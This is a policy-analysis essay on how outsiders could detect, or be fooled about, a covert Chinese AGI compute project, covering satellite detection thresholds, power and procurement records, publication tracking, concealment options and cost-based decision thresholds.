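In late 2026, it is easy to mistake parts of one policy for separate signs of a pivot. Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* describes the blocked sale of Manus to Meta, a requirement for AI companies to seek permission before raising Western money, and the export controls as parts of one system for keeping Chinese AI at home. The travel limits have the same purpose. Counting the sale, export controls and travel limits as three separate weak signs would put the probability of a pivot at 27 percent, but they justify about 14 percent because they belong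 to one policy.

### What outsiders can detect

Satellites are the best tool for finding large data centres, because they don't need China's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellite images reliably reveal sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. These sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment, because a 10-megawatt site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and a building that small would not normally have a row of cooling towers beside it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, whose software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it.

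Huawei's chips should be easier to find than Nvidia's because they use more power for the same amount of computing. At the efficiency of Huawei's campus in Horinger, the detection threshold of 10 megawatts is enough for fewer than 5,000 H100 equivalents. A cluster of 300,000 Ascend 910Cs would need about 500 megawatts, 50 times that threshold. Outsiders would almost certainly see a single site of that size, probably during construction.

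Electricity records would help confirm what a building was for. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, unlike offices. But aluminium smelters and other factories also run continuously, and foreign analysts would need Chinese grid companies to share their records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds that a government could generate power off the grid. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts, and some naval reactors produce that much.

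Procurement notices can reveal details that satellite images can't. If a state telecom company invited bids for 50,000 chips at one address, analysts would learn the owner, the location and perhaps the type of chip months before the site opened. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) also suggests checking social media posts about construction and the records of suppliers, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes using customs data to track key components. This works better for Nvidia chips than for Huawei's, which never cross China's border, though some of their memory does.

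Researchers who joined a secret AGI project would be hard to hide for long. The Hindustan Times article cites a study that tracked 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so outsiders already have a list of names to watch. If many of them stopped publishing, that could be a sign of a pivot. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Papers take months to appear, though, so this sign would come late.

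### What a project could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten think China could actively conceal a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though this would be difficult near the top of that range. A cluster of about 100,000 running for 100 days at 30 percent utilisation could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP if no time were lost to failures. That is roughly ten times the estimated training compute of Kimi K3, but less than xAI used for Grok 3 in early 2025. A hidden cluster could therefore support a larger training run than any known in China, but one still far below the American frontier of late 2026.

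*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that hiding 100,000 H100 equivalents under the sea is feasible but would make repairs extremely difficult, and large training runs need constant repairs. According to the paper, underground sites would be easier to maintain, and buildings disguised as ordinary factories would be the easiest to set up, because trucks could deliver the equipment in normal shipments and nobody would be surprised to see workers arriving.

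Hiding the purpose of a known data centre would be even easier. Satellite images show Horinger, but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a new model. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also warns that an operator could hide extra chips in the server rooms of a declared data centre. Finding them would require inspections, which China has not agreed to.

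A project could spread most of its work across many existing sites, but not a single giant training run. To avoid satellite detection entirely, a 500-megawatt project would need at least 50 small sites, and each would add people who might reveal the project.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) judges that governments can probably see much of their rivals' AI projects as long as frontier training needs many thousands of chips. Better algorithms could change this by reducing the number of chips needed, which would make a project easier to hide each year.

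Outsiders have also already lost track of many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but had located the sites of only 15 percent. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, without naming a company.

The absence of visible signs is less reassuring if Beijing can hide them. In the earlier example, seeing no companies lose chips would lower the probability of a pivot from 10 percent to about 5 percent. If Beijing could hide the transfer so that outsiders would notice it only 20 percent of the time, the probability would fall only to 9 percent.

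### False alarms and missed warnings

The Manhattan Project began partly because of a false alarm. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Scientists in Berlin had discovered fission the previous winter, so it was reasonable to worry. But by 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would take too long, and the work continued on a small scale. The Allies did not learn how little Germany had achieved until late 1944, when investigators captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. By then the American project employed more than 100,000 people. It continued, and the United States used the bomb against Japan.

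Americans have overestimated China's AI ambitions too. The 2017 plan alarmed many of them, but its "megaproject" consisted of dozens of small grants. OpenAI claimed that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030" at around the time that ChinaTalk, which quotes the claim, found no central push for AGI. Like the laboratories that Chinese officials distrust, OpenAI had an interest in making such claims.

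Satellite images can also mislead someone who already suspects a secret project. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* argues that a military complex in Beijing could hide an AGI data centre because it covers about 1,500 acres, is heavily guarded and appears to be partly underground. An ordinary military headquarters would look the same. The images are about as likely with a secret AGI project as without one, so they shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether one exists.

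It is just as easy to dismiss real evidence of a pivot. In August 1964 American analysts saw from satellite photographs that China's nuclear test site could be ready in about two months. They still thought a test before the end of the year unlikely, because they believed China didn't have enough nuclear material. They didn't know about the uranium from Lanzhou, and China tested its bomb on 16 October. An analyst in 2027 might similarly see a huge Chinese data centre and discount it because China is widely believed to put applications first.

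A late warning would leave little time to respond. China could reassign existing chips within weeks and finish a 100-day training run before anyone noticed that its researchers had stopped publishing. The experiments around that run would take longer and give outsiders more chances to notice the pivot, though perhaps not many more.

How sure a government should be before it acts depends on what it plans to do. If acting on a false alarm costs C and failing to act on a real pivot costs M, acting makes sense when the probability of a pivot exceeds

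C ÷ (C + M)

Taking more satellite pictures and asking Beijing for an explanation requires little money or effort. If missing a pivot would be 20 times as bad as taking these steps unnecessarily, they are worthwhile even if the probability of a pivot is only 5 percent. If launching a crash programme unnecessarily would be as bad as failing to launch one when it was needed, launching it is worthwhile only above 50 percent. One strong sign that put the probability at 40 percent would therefore justify the pictures and the inquiry but not a crash programme.

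Science can't settle how much harm would come from misjudging whether a pivot had begun. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes their numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each could accept. Their eventual treaty left out underground tests, because a ban on those would have needed intrusive inspections. In AI, an American crash programme might also provoke the Chinese pivot it was meant to answer, so a false alarm could do more harm than wasting the programme's budget.
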